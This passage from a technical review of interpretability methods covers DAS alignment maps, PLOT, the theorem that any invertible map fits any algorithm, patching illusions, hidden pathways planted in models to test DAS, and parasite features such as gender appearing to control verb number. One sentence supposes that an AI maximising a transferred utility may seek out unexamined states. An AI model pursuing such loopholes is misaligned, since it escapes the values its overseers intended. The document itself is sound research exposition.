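For the carry in Llama, DAS achieved an IIA of only 65 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for neurons. Mueller and colleagues describe this as at best a faint sign of success. In Gemma-2-2B the results were no better than chance. The only non-linear variant of DAS tested on the carry in the shared task also scored 65 per cent in Llama.

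Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear code such as the onion code. Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B works with remainders of the whole sum fits the first explanation, but doesn't rule out a carry somewhere else. Researchers have since reanalysed the carry variable.

An alignment with an IIA of 65 per cent could be slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong in certain cases. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how to find out which. They trained GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", and DAS found an early site that seemed to hold the result, with an IIA of 78 per cent. They then grouped inputs so that swaps within a group almost always worked.

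In one group, "A and B" was false, so the result equaled C. In the other, "A and B" was true, so the result was always true. The site held only C, and swaps between the two groups mostly failed. An alignment like this could give the right utility for ordinary patients but the wrong one for the untreated patient who recovers.

### Searching for the site

Using DAS also requires finding the right layer, usually by training a separate rotation for each one. Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, avoids most of this training. It records how swapping each concept changes the high-level model's output over many pairs of inputs, and how swapping each candidate site changes the network's output. It then pairs concepts with sites that have similar effects, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections while minimizing the total mismatch. PLOT can turn the best matches directly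 into an intervention, without gradient training, or use them to choose a layer for DAS.

Each cell below gives the IIA in per cent and the running time. The tasks are hierarchical equality, 4-bit addition in a small recurrent network, and multiple choice in Gemma-2-2B. For the last two tasks, the PLOT columns show the two-stage version of PLOT, which first chooses a time step or layer and then searches within it.

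| Task | PLOT on neurons | PLOT on principal components | PLOT, then DAS | DAS everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 99.3 (4 s) | not reported | not reported | 99.7 (184 s) |
| Addition | 79.2 (20 s) | 93.6 (20 s) | 99.1 (15 s) | 99.1 (55 s) |
| Multiple choice | 83.3 (49 min) | 86.1 (68 min) | 87.5 (25 min) | 89.6 (510 min) |

Using PLOT to select the layer saves a lot of time and reduces accuracy only slightly. PLOT's direct interventions are less clearly an improvement, because on multiple choice a learned mask over principal components was about as accurate (85.7 per cent) and took only 15 minutes.

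The equality result is surprising because neurons now match rotations almost exactly on the task that first seemed to require rotation. But PLOT moves each neuron by a multiple (up to 16) of the difference between source and base, rather than simply swapping its value. Unless the multiple is 1, the neuron's new value depends on its old one, so this isn't a hard intervention. PLOT also lets two concepts use the same neurons. The result therefore shows that the original neuron baselines were too low, but not that the network satisfies the clustering rule.

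### How much does a rotation gain?

The gain from rotation is largest in small networks that have to keep several intermediate results in one narrow layer. In the addition network, DAS found the carries with an IIA of 99 per cent, while PLOT reached 79 per cent using neurons. In language models, rotation typically adds 7 points for an intermediate variable and nothing for the final answer. The fit for the carry in Llama is still poor after a gain of 7 points.

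A rotation can also make the clusters much smaller. In one of Chang and colleagues' runs on Gemma-2-2B, the neuron mask for the position of the answer selected 1,152 of the 2,304 coordinates, while DAS needed 32 dimensions. Average IIA over five runs was 79 per cent for neurons and 92 per cent for DAS. The smaller size may matter more for the clustering rule than the 13-point gain in IIA, because many concepts can hardly have disjoint clusters if each cluster takes up half a layer.

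Some of the gain probably comes from flexibility alone. A mask has one yes-or-no setting per neuron, whereas a rotation has millions of adjustable numbers, which DAS trains on the same kind of swaps later used to score it.

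## What does a perfect fit show if any invertible map is allowed?

A non-linear map, unlike a rotation, can move each activation in a different way. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map only has to be invertible, then under five conditions any network that solves a task can be fitted perfectly to any algorithm for that task. When those conditions hold, the existence of a perfect fit is no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

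### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers the kind of intervention that DAS can test. Sutter and colleagues call an intervention *input-restricted* if it inserts only values that arise on some real input or after other interventions of the same kind. In the medical example, fixing the bacteria count at zero is input-restricted, but fixing it at 900,000 is not. An algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of a network if some alignment map, with suitable clusters, makes the square hold for all input-restricted interventions. Full distributed abstraction is stricter because the square must also hold for interventions that insert any other value, but researchers check the restricted version in practice.

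The five conditions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. Finite texts qualify, and so do digital images.
2. Every layer keeps inputs distinct, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation in that layer makes the rest of the network give that output, without a tie.
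4. The network has room for the algorithm. It needs a neuron for each variable, in layers that match the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights meets the second condition with probability 1, even though operations such as ReLU can discard information. Two different texts produce the same activations only if some weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of texts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, which real computers lack. Sutter and colleagues also checked 1.28 million random inputs to a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same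 activation.

The third condition can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, which may have words it can never output. Earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

### How the map does the work

Four patients are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a network reads whether a patient is well (W) and whether somebody can care for them at home (C), and outputs "home" if both are true and "stay" otherwise.

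| Patient | W | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | home |
| 2 | yes | no | stay |
| 3 | no | yes | stay |
| 4 | no | no | stay |

The proposed algorithm stores W in a variable and then combines it with C. We look for W in one layer. All we know about the layer is that each of the four patients produces a different activation there.

Let φ give patient 1's activation the coordinates (1, 1), patient 2's the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate is the cluster for W, and the second is unused. Each coordinate alone identifies the patient, so τ₁ can compute W from the first coordinate using a list that also marks patients 1 and 2.

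Now move W from patient 2 into a run on patient 3. The result has the coordinates (2, 3), which belong to no patient, so φ⁻¹ may send them to any activation that is still free. The algorithm predicts "home", because patient 2 is well and patient 3 has a carer. We therefore pick an activation that makes the network output "home", and the third condition guarantees that there is one. The other swaps work in the same way:

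| | W from patient 1 | W from patient 2 | W from patient 3 | W from patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on patient 1 | home* | home | stay | stay |
| Run on patient 2 | stay | stay* | stay | stay |
| Run on patient 3 | home | home | stay* | stay |
| Run on patient 4 | stay | stay | stay | stay* |

The asterisks mark the four cells in which nothing changes, so the network has to give the right answer there. In the other twelve, the map determines the activation, which must lead to "home" in three cells and "stay" in nine. The resulting IIA is 100 per cent.

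The network contributed very little to this. It had different activations for different patients and could produce both outputs. Everything specific to the algorithm came from the list of patients and the choice of activations for the twelve free cells.

A different algorithm fits just as well. Its variable D records whether W and C differ, and it outputs "home" if D is "no" and the chart shows that the patient is well. The coordinates can stay the same, and only the choices in the free cells change. For example, moving D from patient 4 into a run on patient 1 should give "home", while moving W instead should give "stay".

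The full proof does this layer by layer for an infinite list of inputs. Only countably many activations need labels, so each new coordinate can be a real number that identifies the whole activation. There are also enough free activations for the swaps. A network is continuous, so an activation that clearly leads to "home" still does after a small enough change. Each output therefore has uncountably many activations, more than the countably many swaps can use.

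Sutter and colleagues describe the constructed map as extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network and every input. A rotation cannot overfit in this way, because fixing its coordinates also fixes the result of each swap.

### Maps learned from data

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps with DAS and compared three kinds: groups of neurons, orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), and reversible networks. Each layer of a reversible network adds to some coordinates an amount computed from the others, so subtracting the same amount undoes the change.

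The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task. Orthogonal maps again fitted the equalities much better in the first layer than in the third, but a ten-layer reversible network used as the map fitted them nearly perfectly in all three layers. The earlier conclusion that the equalities are represented in the first layer therefore depended on allowing only orthogonal maps.

The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

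For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the limited capacity of the reversible network, which reached over 99 per cent on its training data when given 1,000 examples but never exceeded 55 per cent when given 1.28 million.

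The trained network also made the necessary information hard to extract. Among the sampled inputs, the closest pair was about 0.085 apart on average. In the third layer, the closest pair was only 0.0003 apart, while inputs that differed in at least one of the two equalities stayed at least 0.015 apart. The layer still encodes an object's identity, but in differences so small that a map would have to magnify them greatly to recover it.

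### When the right algorithm is known

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that one. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs matches too. Two algorithms solve this:

- Algorithm A checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. It answers "true" if either check succeeds.
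- Algorithm B checks whether the middle pair matches, and whether at least one outer pair matches. It answers "true" if both checks succeed.

To build in an algorithm, they fixed the clusters of neurons in the second layer and adjusted the network's weights until interchange interventions on those clusters gave the predicted answers. Then they froze the network and searched for both algorithms in that layer. The table gives approximate IIA in per cent:

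| Algorithm built into the network | Orthogonal map, A | Orthogonal map, B | Reversible network, A | Reversible network, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | near 100 | near 100 |
| B | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The orthogonal maps picked out the right algorithm each time, but the reversible networks fitted the wrong one about as well as the right one. This failure is more damaging than the result for random weights, because nobody would look for human concepts in an untrained network, while a researcher who studies a trained one usually doesn't know which algorithm it uses.

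The test favoured the orthogonal maps because training had put the variables into separate groups of neurons. The test would be harder for these maps if a network stored its variables in a non-linear code.

### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia suite, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to somebody, stopping before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Juana".

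The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. If the giver is the first person, the algorithm outputs the second name. Otherwise, it outputs the first. The interventions replaced this variable in the middle layer, using half of the layer's dimensions.

Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet the reversible networks found an alignment at every size. The fit was perfect for all four models when their weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two smallest after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions, which would make the information in them harder to extract.

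A perfect IIA for a model that can't do the task violates the theorem's fifth condition, but the table for the four patients shows how it can happen. The model's own mistakes appear only in the cells with asterisks, where φ and φ⁻¹ cancel, so the map has no effect. A typical test combines two different inputs, and there the map can produce an activation that leads to the right answer.

The map's training curve also suggests that the map learned the task. For the 31-million-parameter model with random weights, the map's error stayed flat for about 2,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. Researchers call this pattern grokking when it occurs in a network learning a task.

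The checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model show how the result depends on the map. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training:

| Alignment map | IIA over the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including random weights |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | mostly nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
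| Orthogonal | rises with the model's own accuracy, nearly perfect at the end |

Only the orthogonal map's score tracks how well the model can do the task. The eight-layer map scores almost the same before and after the model learns the task, so its score is not evidence of what the model has learned.

A poor fit is not conclusive either. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of this model, the reversible network found no alignment for one copy, even though that copy had learned the task. They blame the map's training procedure, which they had not tuned much.

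### New names and new inputs

In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, so a map could memorise how the model represents each name. Sutter and colleagues ran a further test on the 410-million-parameter model, with no names shared between the two sets. For the model with random weights, even the reversible network no longer found a working alignment. For the trained model, the reversible network still fitted perfectly and the orthogonal map fitted reasonably well.

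Testing on new names is therefore useful. The alignment with random weights failed on them, which showed that it was a product of the map, while the alignment with the trained model held. But the trained model had learned the task, and Sutter and colleagues did not test a rival algorithm on it, so the result doesn't show that new names would reveal a wrong algorithm in a trained model.

There is reason to doubt that they would. In the equality task and the task with three pairs, the objects are lists of random numbers, so almost every object in the test data is new, and a memorised list like the one for the four patients would not work. Yet the reversible networks scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, and they fitted both algorithms to networks trained to use only one. In these experiments the maps had probably learned to compare the objects themselves, which also works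 for new objects.

So a map can generalise either because it picks out the network's own variable or because it has learned to compute that variable from other information in the layer. Testing the map on new inputs of the same kind doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Accuracy against complexity

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly, such as W in the onion code, but if we allow more flexible maps, we may find concepts that the network doesn't use. A more flexible map generally fits better, and there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a better fit justifies.

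Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A probe that is too simple misses concepts, and one that is too powerful can learn the concept on its own. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or control for a probe's complexity but never settled how complex a probe should be. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test whether a concept affects the network's behaviour. But a flexible alignment map, like a powerful probe, can learn the concept on its own.

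Keeping the map small helps only a little. For networks trained in the ordinary way on the three pairs, maps built from single-layer reversible networks fitted algorithm A almost perfectly, even when that layer was very narrow. However wide the maps were, they never fitted algorithm B perfectly in the trained networks' second layer. This may mean that the trained networks did not use B, but Sutter and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. The low score for the first object shows why they are cautious, since that information was present but the map was too weak to extract it.

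Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case which maps to allow. Someone with reason to believe that the relevant concepts are linear may restrict the maps to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view for the 410-million-parameter model, because the linear fit tracked the model's learning, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

### Does the network implement the algorithm anyway?

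One can also accept the theorem and deny that it is a disaster. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects it to a long-running dispute about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this is trivially easy if one may freely match physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers replied that the match must also respect the causal relations between the system's parts. The new theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it guarantees the fit even though the square takes causal relations into account.

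Geiger and colleagues define implementation as distributed abstraction, relative to a chosen class of alignment maps, and are willing to accept even the class of all invertible maps. On their view, a causal explanation shows how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. A perfect alignment does both for the interventions it covers, and it lets us set one variable without changing the others. The proof can even be used as a procedure for controlling the network.

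They illustrate the issue with a circuit for the equality task. It stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. We can work out the missing fact because the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. With that change of coordinates, the circuit implements the algorithm that computes both equalities. However, setting the first equality to "match" now requires both fixing the first stored value and replacing the rule for the answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

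Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues answer that such intuitions are about what makes a good explanation, not about implementation. A true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little. We usually want an explanation to cover untested inputs, the effects of further training, and incompletely specified tasks.

Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses a general rule, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. Such a prediction about a network is reliable only if the alignment uses variables that the network itself uses. If the map imposes other variables, there is little reason to expect the alignment to hold on new inputs.

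They also argue that the maps are very hard to find in practice, even with reversible networks. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not for most of the others that Sutter and colleagues tried.

For the transfer of values, their concession matters more than their defence. The transferred utility has to score states that nobody has examined, and an AI that maximises it may seek out those states, so control over tested cases is not enough. Before anyone can rely on a state map, it therefore has to meet requirements close to those they set for a good explanation.

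### Several algorithms for one network

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that algorithms and circuits (the parts of a network that drive its behaviour) have a many-to-many relationship, as Sun and Toneva (2026) report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Researchers can start from a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network, or start from a circuit and then interpret it, but neither procedure is certain to lead to a single answer. Sutter and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it.

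Different algorithms can fit the same network without conflicting. The algorithm with both equalities and the one with only the left equality both fit the equality network, but they don't conflict because the second is the first with one variable left out. A person's model of a patient may likewise be coarser than a doctor's without being wrong.

Differences between maps are more serious when they concern a concept that people value, and this can happen even with a single algorithm. In the example with four patients, moving W from patient 1 into a run on patient 2 should give "stay", because patient 2 has no carer. Moving W from patient 4 into a run on patient 1 should also give "stay", because patient 4 is ill. We can exchange the two activations that φ⁻¹ assigns to these cells, and all 16 tests still succeed. But τ₁ maps the first cell to "well" and the second to "ill", so two maps with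 a perfect IIA now assign opposite values of W to the same activation. A utility that depends on W then changes with the choice of map.

If any invertible map is allowed, a perfect IIA is compatible with almost any claim about what the network's states mean. A learned map that works on new kinds of input is better evidence, since the layer must then contain the information in a form that carries over to those inputs. Even then, the map rather than the network may compute the concept.

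Restricting the maps to rotations rules out the theorem's construction, and rotations did identify the right algorithm in the two networks where it was known. But in the Pythia experiments, the orthogonal map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

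## Can a linear map find a concept the network does not use?

The proof for arbitrary invertible maps uses a map that gives every activation its own label and destination, which a linear map can't do. But a linear map can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network. If one direction separates the inputs by some concept and another affects the output, a swap can turn a difference in the concept into a change in the output, even if the network never uses the concept. Rotations can do this too, but other linear maps do it much more easily.

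### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Suppose a concept occupies one coordinate of a linear alignment map. Replacing that coordinate in the base activation h_b with its value from the source activation h_s gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w$$

The reading direction r is the row of the map's matrix that computes the coordinate, and the writing direction w is the matching column of the inverse matrix. The dot product of r with the source activation minus the base activation measures how much the two differ in the concept, and the intervention moves the base activation by that amount along w. Since a matrix times its inverse is the identity, r · w must equal 1, but otherwise we can choose r and w freely. If the map is a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector.

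Suppose D and S are perpendicular unit vectors, where D separates the inputs and S steers the output. Source and base differ by Δ along D and not at all along S. A rotation that uses the direction (D + S)/√2 reads a difference of Δ/√2 and writes it along the same direction. This moves the activation by Δ/2 along S, the furthest a rotation can move it using any mixture of D and S. A general linear map can read along D + εS and write along S/ε. The dot product of these two vectors is still 1, but the activation now moves by Δ/ε along S. If ε is 0.1, that is 20 times as far as with the rotation.

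The extra distance arises when the linear map is inverted. If d and s are the components along D and S, the map can use the coordinates z₁ = d + εs and z₂ = d, so that s = (z₁ − z₂)/ε. Both coordinates contain d, but the swap changes it only in z₁. The inverse map divides this mismatch by ε, which produces a large change in s.

Suppose a network records which ward a patient is in (d = −1 for north, +1 for south) but sends a patient home only if s is positive. Two patients, one in each ward, both have s = −1. We run the network on the northern patient and insert the ward of the southern one:

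| Swap | d | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | stay |
| Along D | +1 | −1 | stay |
| Along (D + S)/√2 | 0 | 0 | on the boundary |
| Read along D + 0.5S, write along S/0.5 | −1 | 3 | home |

Judging by the last swap alone, one would think that the ward influences the decision.

### The patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described the 45-degree version of this problem. In this account, D differs between the inputs but is *causally disconnected*, meaning that it lies in the null space of everything downstream, so changing it alone has no effect. S is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but has about the same value on both inputs. Patching along (D + S)/√2 can change the output because the difference in D also shifts the value along S.

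Their toy network copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third neuron carries the signal. The table shows two ways of moving the value 5 into a run on 1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
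| Swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the right answer, but the diagonal swap leaves neuron 3 at its old value and gets the missing 4 from neuron 2, which is inactive on every input.

Makelov and colleagues also looked for this in real models. When GPT-2 did the task with two names, DAS found a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer played a negligible role. In a task about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

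They argued that similar directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two parts of a network that communicate a concept, because the MLP's output weights have a large null space. They found it implausible that all those layers represent the concept. But they did not reject subspace patching altogether. They found a direction for name position in the residual stream that held up in further experiments on how the network uses it.

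### Is it wrong to use a null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". As they describe it, the test for an illusion is to remove the part of a direction that lies in the null space and patch along the rest. The direction fails the test if most of the effect disappears.

Wu and colleagues applied this test to neuron 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into the null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and the remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects neuron 3. They explain that the inputs naturally cause variation in the null space, and a faithful representation need not exclude it.

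The result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues note it is in the original code. Patching along the rescaled remainder gives 5 again, not the even smaller effect they expect. The same is true of the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, so both it and neuron 3 pass the rescaled test. Without rescaling, neuron 3 keeps 20 per cent of its effect and the suspect direction keeps 40 per cent, so neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network.

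Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. In the MLP layers, the directions for name position had an IIA of at most 4.2 per cent, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, based on how far a patch reduces the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, which can be high even if the answer rarely changes. One direction scored 46.7 per cent on this measure but had an IIA of only 4.2 per cent. In the residual stream, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 70 per cent.

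In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this only tests an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and any network that gives answers will fit that algorithm. They would train each direction on many examples and test it on others.

The reply shows that using a null space doesn't prove an error, but the diagonal swap still isn't good evidence about how the toy network normally copies a number, because no input produces the activation (3, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues would call the result a discovery about distributed representations, and it does show something the network *can* do. But finding out which concepts the network uses requires knowing what it does without the patch.

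### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call a patched activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range the network naturally produces for the intended class.

Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found divergence in practice with three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task.

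Some divergence is also necessary. The combination of "untreated" and "well" occurs only under intervention, so testing whether "treated" and "well" are separate may require an activation the network has never produced. A rule against all divergence would prohibit the combinations that make clusters useful.

Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish harmless from *pernicious* divergence. Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it does not change what later layers compute, for instance because they depend only on the sign of a coordinate and the sign stays the same. It is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Whether a divergence is harmless can depend on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

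Their example is a small circuit with three ReLU units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Natural inputs in class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B can activate the third unit and switch the answer to A. In an extended version of the circuit, the same patch gives A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, so testing only the first context would miss the side effect.

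To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the alignment map's training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended combination of concept values. On the Alpaca task, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, maps trained this way transferred better to new classes. But the method needs natural examples of the intended combination, and it penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, which Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell apart.

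To study this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with these planted pathways, it usually found them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the three kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their usual range accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that actually carry gender, it still succeeded, mostly through planted pathways.

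Measuring how far a patched activation lies from its nearest natural neighbours did not detect these cases. On the gender task, patched activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded genuinely. A test on later neurons worked better. It forces them back into the range they have on natural inputs with the same output, then checks how much of the decision remains. This detected most pathways that push single neurons out of range, but was unreliable for pathways that keep every neuron in range and combine their values in an unusual way.

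The planted pathways were designed to be effective, so these figures don't show how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models. Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent for successful verb-agreement interventions at the last word, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the genuine directions.

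### Parasite features

An ordinary alignment can also be wrong. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but nothing else in the model uses it, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a map that joins this neuron to the direction for singular and plural verbs can make it seem that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that "the woman next to the counter" would take "are".

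Here the model uses the steering direction whenever it chooses between "is" and "are", so that direction isn't dormant. The discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, needn't lie in a null space either. Real models don't have this artificial neuron, but they represent gender and may use it for other purposes, such as choosing pronouns. A *parasite feature* is an alignment that uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a causally independent steering direction. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case.

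The difficult part of this definition is "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues leave informal. They think it is usually enough that either the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. The argument from training data is strong for gender and verb number in English, but weaker for a concept that might be part of the computation.

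Downstream tests like Liu and Chen's may well miss parasite features, because after a successful swap, later neurons could activate just as they do in an ordinary sentence with a plural verb.

### When is a parasite guaranteed?

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can align a network with a proposed one-variable algorithm under three conditions:

1. A steering direction S exists. Beyond a threshold δ_steer on one side, the network gives the output that the algorithm gives when the feature is true. Beyond the same distance on the other side, it gives the output for false.
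2. A discriminative direction D exists. Inputs with a true feature lie more than δ_disc from zero on one side, and the others lie more than δ_disc from zero on the opposite side.
3. D and S are not parallel, and the classes are compact enough:

$$2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} > (\delta_{\text{steer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{max}})\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$$

Here ε_gap is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold, ε_max is the largest distance of any activation from zero along S, and ε_spread is the largest difference along D within a class.

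If D and S are perpendicular, the swap in the proof reads along D and writes along D + λS, where λ is an amplification factor we can choose freely. Suppose the two classes lie just over 1 from zero along D, on opposite sides, and each varies by at most 0.1. Suppose also that activations lie between −1 and 1 along S, with thresholds at −2 and 2. A swap between classes must then move the activation by more than 3 along S to guarantee that the output changes, while a swap within a class must move it by less than 1 to keep the output the same. Since the difference along D is more than 2 between classes and at most 0.1 within them, any λ between 1.5 and 10 works.

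These conditions do not require D and S to be related, so the theorem applies to gender and verb number just as it does to a genuine feature.

The proof uses two assumptions that the conditions don't state. The network's answer must already match the algorithm's, because a swap within a class only preserves the existing answer. And if an activation lies between the thresholds, where the definition of S doesn't determine the output, small movements of the activation must leave the output unchanged. These activations matter because if every activation lay beyond a threshold and every answer were already right, S alone would separate the classes and D would be unnecessary for the map.

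Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but with stricter conditions, so a rotation is less likely than other linear maps to find a concept the network does not use, though it still can. A rotation can't amplify the separation along D, so δ_disc must be greater than ε_max + δ_steer. In the numerical example, the classes would have to lie more than 3 from zero instead of just over 1. The spread within each class, added up along D and S, must also be less than 2ε_gap. The printed proof swaps along D − S, which pushes the activation the wrong way, but the same argument works with D + S.

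### Making gender control verb number

Sutter and colleagues then tried to produce parasites in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The intervention swaps only the first coordinate.

In Pythia-1b, they trained such a map to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so the model normally prefers a singular verb for both. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. The map strongly affected the choice of verb across layers, and did so more consistently than a rotation.

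In two other models, the best layer gave these results, converted here from a logarithmic scale. Each figure shows roughly how many times the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form against the original one:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus 2-dimensional linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 8 | 17 |

A large factor doesn't always change the preferred verb, because the original preference may be even stronger. But in GPT-2 Medium the plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map, so restricting DAS to rotations did not prevent the parasite in that model.

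A map for a concept the network does not use can still work on words it was not trained on. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. Swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. The model already represents the general difference between food and entertainment, so the map works for new foods too.

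### The carry, found at last?

Rotations failed to align the interpretability benchmark's carry variable for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. This case is more worrying than the idea that gender determines verb number, which nobody would seriously propose, because researchers had good reason to look for a carry.

With the 2-dimensional linear map, swaps of the carry that should change the answer by 10 worked well, especially in layer 20. Taken alone, this result would suggest that Llama uses the carry and that rotations were too rigid to find it.

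Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. All nine worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. No sensible method of addition uses the carry to add 3, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses it to add 10.

They also removed the 2-dimensional subspace from the activation. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, slightly more than when they removed random 2-dimensional subspaces, which gave 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. If both ones digits are random, 45 per cent of sums need a carry, so a model that lost the carry completely should make far more mistakes.

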